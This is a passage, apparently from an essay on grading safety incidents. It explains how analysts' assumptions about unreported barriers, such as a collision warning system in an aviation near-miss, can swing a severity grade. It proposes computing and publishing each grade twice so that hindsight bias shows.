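Missing information leaves more room for bias. If a report doesn't establish whether a barrier remained or failed, analysts in the European scheme mark it as "assumed" to have done one or the other, and an assumed barrier has the same weight as a known one. Suppose a pilot in a large airliner sees another aircraft and turns away in time, and the report doesn't say whether the collision warning system was working. The pilot's action counts for 2, and late recovery and protections for 1 each. If the analyst assumes the warning system worked, *W* is 7 and the score is X4, in the yellow zone, with a value of 100.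 If the analyst assumes it failed, *W* is 4 and the score is X2, in the red zone, with a value of 10,000.

Someone who knows that both aircraft landed safely may more readily assume that the system worked. No study here tested this, but the anaesthesiologists made a similar judgment from similarly incomplete notes, and they judged the same care more harshly when it was followed by a permanent injury. Coders of AI incidents would have to make many such assumptions.

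Staged disclosure would help. An easier precaution is to calculate each grade twice, once with every assumed barrier in place and once with every assumed barrier failed, and to publish both. If the warning system is the only barrier in doubt in the near-collision, the two grades would be X4 and X2, and an investigator would know to find out whether the system was switched on.
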